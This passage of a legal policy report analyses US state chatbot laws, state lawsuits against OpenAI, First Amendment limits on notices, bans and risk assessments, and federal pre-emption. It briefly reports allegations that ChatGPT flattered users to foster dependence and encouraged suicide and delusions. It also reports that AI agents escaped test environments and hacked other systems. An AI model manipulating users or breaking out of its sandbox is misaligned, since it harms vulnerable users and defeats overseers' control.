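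No state seems to have brought a case under a chatbot statute, although New York's Article 47 has been in force for 13 months. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the unit has a leader but is still building its team, and that the attorney general's office expects S9051B to take effect in June 2027. The bill's text gives 1 January, the date used so far in this report, but the enforcing office's date is probably the better guide for operators. A chapter amendment could explain the difference.

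States have been much more active under general consumer law. Kentucky reportedly filed the first state suit against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against the company, with the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Texas sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

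The eight October suits mainly allege deception. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, for example by encouraging suicide, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent, and they accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

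OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figure that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on the chatbot. Even with an average that low, teenagers could still include a small group of very heavy users, the users the states are worried about.

The states had little choice but to rely on consumer law. The companion chatbot laws in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska don't take effect until 2027, and the other five states weren't on the September list of states that had passed one. Consumer law also protects adults, covers conduct from before the chatbot laws existed, and applies whether or not ChatGPT counts as a companion.

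Consumer law has drawbacks, though. A company that makes few public claims about safety is harder to sue for deception, and courts in different states could reach opposite results on nearly identical complaints. A judgment or settlement also binds only the companies in the case. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI, commenting on the October suits, similarly called for industry-wide policies.

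Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would concern the duties on developers of powerful models, not companion chatbots or AI notices. Article 50's notice duty has applied for only four months, and there seems to be no public record of a fine under it.

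### Notices and reports under free-speech law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts both laws that make companies speak and laws that stop them from speaking. Courts examine some of these laws much more strictly than others.

The most lenient test for compelled statements comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to mention that they might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome.

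Under strict scrutiny, by contrast, the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive way of serving it. Courts usually apply this test to laws that target speech because of its content, and few such laws survive.

An AI notice should easily pass the *Zauderer* test because it is true, concerns the operator's own product, and takes up one line. Size and frequency could still matter. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a San Francisco rule that would have required health warnings to fill a fifth of the space on advertisements for sugary drinks. A one-sentence notice every hour is a much smaller burden, but a full-screen notice every five minutes might not be. The text of a crisis referral should also pass, since a phone number is unlikely to be controversial.

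Warnings are more vulnerable to legal challenge. SB 243 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is a judgement about risk. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, is challenging California's mental-health warning labels for social media, arguing that the state can't force services to "act as a mouthpiece" (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). In November it brought a similar case against New York's labels (Foster 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

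Nobody disputes that ChatGPT is software, whereas people disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. A notice that the chatbot has no feelings would be easier to challenge in court than a notice only that it is an AI, because some philosophers consider it an open question whether chatbots have feelings.

Reporting duties are harder to defend in court when they require a company to take a position. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, made large social media companies report to the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated that content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that deciding what counts as hate speech means taking a side on a controversial subject, so it applied strict scrutiny instead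 of the *Zauderer* test. In February 2025, California settled the case and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

Requiring operators to report a yearly count of crisis referrals looks much safer in court, because they can give a number without expressing an opinion about contested speech. The same is true of most of the figures in Colorado's draft rules. A state would take a greater risk if it made operators explain what they regard as excessive praise or emotional dependence.

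NetChoice (2026) also raised practical objections to Colorado's reports. It criticised raw referral counts, and it wanted detection techniques and adversarial test results kept confidential because users could exploit them to get around the safeguards. That is a good reason to withhold some details from the public, but not from the regulator.

### Why a risk assessment can restrict speech

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), about three weeks before *X Corp.*, shows why a process duty may not be the safest choice constitutionally, even though it doesn't tell the company what to say or build.

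California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to assess online services that children were likely to use. Among other risks, a company had to consider whether its design could expose children to harmful or "potentially harmful" content, and then plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that this duty was likely unconstitutional. Companies would have to form opinions about which lawful material harms children, report them to the state on request, and limit children's access accordingly. Keller's *Regulating platform risk and design* quotes the court's finding that the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the state".

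Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, argues that legislators often use words such as "design" and "risk mitigation" as euphemisms for restricting lawful speech. To see how a company might interpret such a law, Keller asked a customised version of ChatGPT how to comply with a proposed federal child-safety bill. It listed nine categories of content to keep from children. One was violent content, although the Supreme Court has held that California couldn't ban sales of violent video games to minors. A cautious compliance department could easily reach the same conclusion, though ChatGPT's answer isn't evidence of what the bill means.

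SB 1119's assessment requirement has a similar weakness. One of the four harms it covers is severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm. To assess that harm, an operator may have to decide which of its chatbot's replies are bad for children, and it must then take measures against them. Keeping the assessment private may not be enough for the requirement to survive in court, because the Design Code's assessments were confidential too.

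California has better arguments this time. An operator would assess its own chatbot, not posts by millions of other people, and "severe and foreseeable" harm is much narrower than "potentially harmful" content. The Ninth Circuit also did not rule out assessments of other kinds of risk. For example, an operator can test whether a voice mode reduces children's sleep, or whether the app leaks their data, without judging any message. A court could uphold those parts of the assessment even if it rejected the part about emotionally harmful replies.

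After the ruling, a district judge blocked the whole Design Code again in March 2025, and California appealed. NetChoice, which brought the case, has itself urged Colorado to judge an operator's safeguards by its testing and internal documentation instead of by technology mandates that would soon be out of date. An operator would keep those records to defend itself, whereas the Design Code required companies to produce an assessment for the state.

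### Bans, limits and the status of chatbot speech

The answer for New York's twelve banned features depends partly on whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025, in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI in a Florida federal court, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her ruling.

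The argument against protecting a model's replies as speech is that no person chooses or intends any particular reply. The arguments for protection are that developers train a model to express some things and avoid others, and that readers have an interest in an answer even if a machine wrote it. The argument about readers seems stronger, because a court could accept it without deciding whether software can speak.

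If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a ban on flattery or personal opinions is hard to defend because it restricts what the chatbot says. NetChoice calls Colorado's standard on simulating emotional dependence "blatantly content-based" and says it invites strict scrutiny. But it also proposed narrower categories: replies that discourage a child's real relationships, claim exclusivity or penalise the child for leaving. New York could defend a ban on those much more easily than a ban on phrases such as "good question". Its ban on sexual content is also easier to defend, because the Supreme Court has long given states more freedom to keep such material from minors.

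Fixed limits on use should be easier to defend in court because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. The closest rulings concern a California law that stops social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without parental consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block that law, reasoning that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting aren't protected speech. A default time limit could still be challenged because it eventually cuts a child off from every subject, including homework.

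In November Google, Meta and TikTok challenged a newer Californian law that limits personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16. They argue that it overrides editorial discretion and parental choice, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). The parental-choice argument would be weaker against SB 1119, which lets a parent with a linked account change the limits.

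Age checks raise a further problem because they burden adults. NetChoice points to injunctions it won against such laws in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana, but not all the precedents favor it. A federal appeals court later let Mississippi's law take effect while the case continued, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites. *Paxton* may not help New York much, however, because a general-purpose assistant is very different from a pornography site.

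| Duty | Closest precedent | Likely prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice; text of a crisis referral | *Zauderer* | Strong |
| Warning that chatbots may not suit minors | Pending cases on social media labels | Uncertain |
| Yearly referral count | *X Corp.*, which concerned opinions rather than counts | Strong |
| Assessment of emotional harm | *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Uncertain |
| Assessment of sleep loss or data leaks | The room left by *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Fairly strong |
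| Ban on sexual content for minors | Supreme Court rulings on minors | Fairly strong |
| Ban on flattery or opinions | The ruling on violent video games | Weak, if replies are protected speech |
| Time limits | Rulings on California's feed law | Uncertain |

The suits that have drawn press attention concern social media laws, not SB 243, SB 1119 or S9051B. That may change as the chatbot duties approach their starting dates. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and TikTok sued less than two months before California's feed limits were due to take effect. If a court strikes down the flattery ban in S9051B, the severability clause should preserve the other eleven items.

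### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act already blocks many state claims over content that somebody else provided. A chatbot operator can't easily argue that somebody else wrote its chatbot's replies, so Section 230 probably offers it little protection. Google has a better chance of relying on Section 230 in the PolyBuzz case because another company made the app.

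Congress has considered going much further by imposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. When the idea returned that autumn, 36 state attorneys general urged Congress to reject it, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Congress has not since replaced the states' rules with a general federal law, and in late October 2026 Levy still described it as doing little to regulate AI.

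In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding. The order can't override a state statute by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. After the task force was set up, ML Strategies, a government relations firm, wrote that there was no public sign the task force had begun any action.

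The order does treat some duties differently. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" or compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state requirements. Reporting duties are the only ones the order proposes to replace with a federal standard. The complaint about truthful outputs fits the chatbot laws poorly, because a chatbot can stop flattering children without becoming less truthful.

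The order called for federal legislation that would override state AI laws but exempt child-safety protections. The exemption would probably cover both New York's bans on certain features and California's risk-assessment requirements, because it depends more on whom a law protects than on the kind of duty it imposes. It might not cover AI notices and crisis protocols for adults. The exemption also applies only to the proposed legislation, so the task force could still challenge a child-safety law in court.

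A lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal predicted that the order would push states towards narrower laws aimed at particular harms. Oregon, Washington and Colorado enacted chatbot laws within six months of the order. New York's ban is aimed at harm to children, but it is not narrow, because its definition covers most general-purpose assistants.
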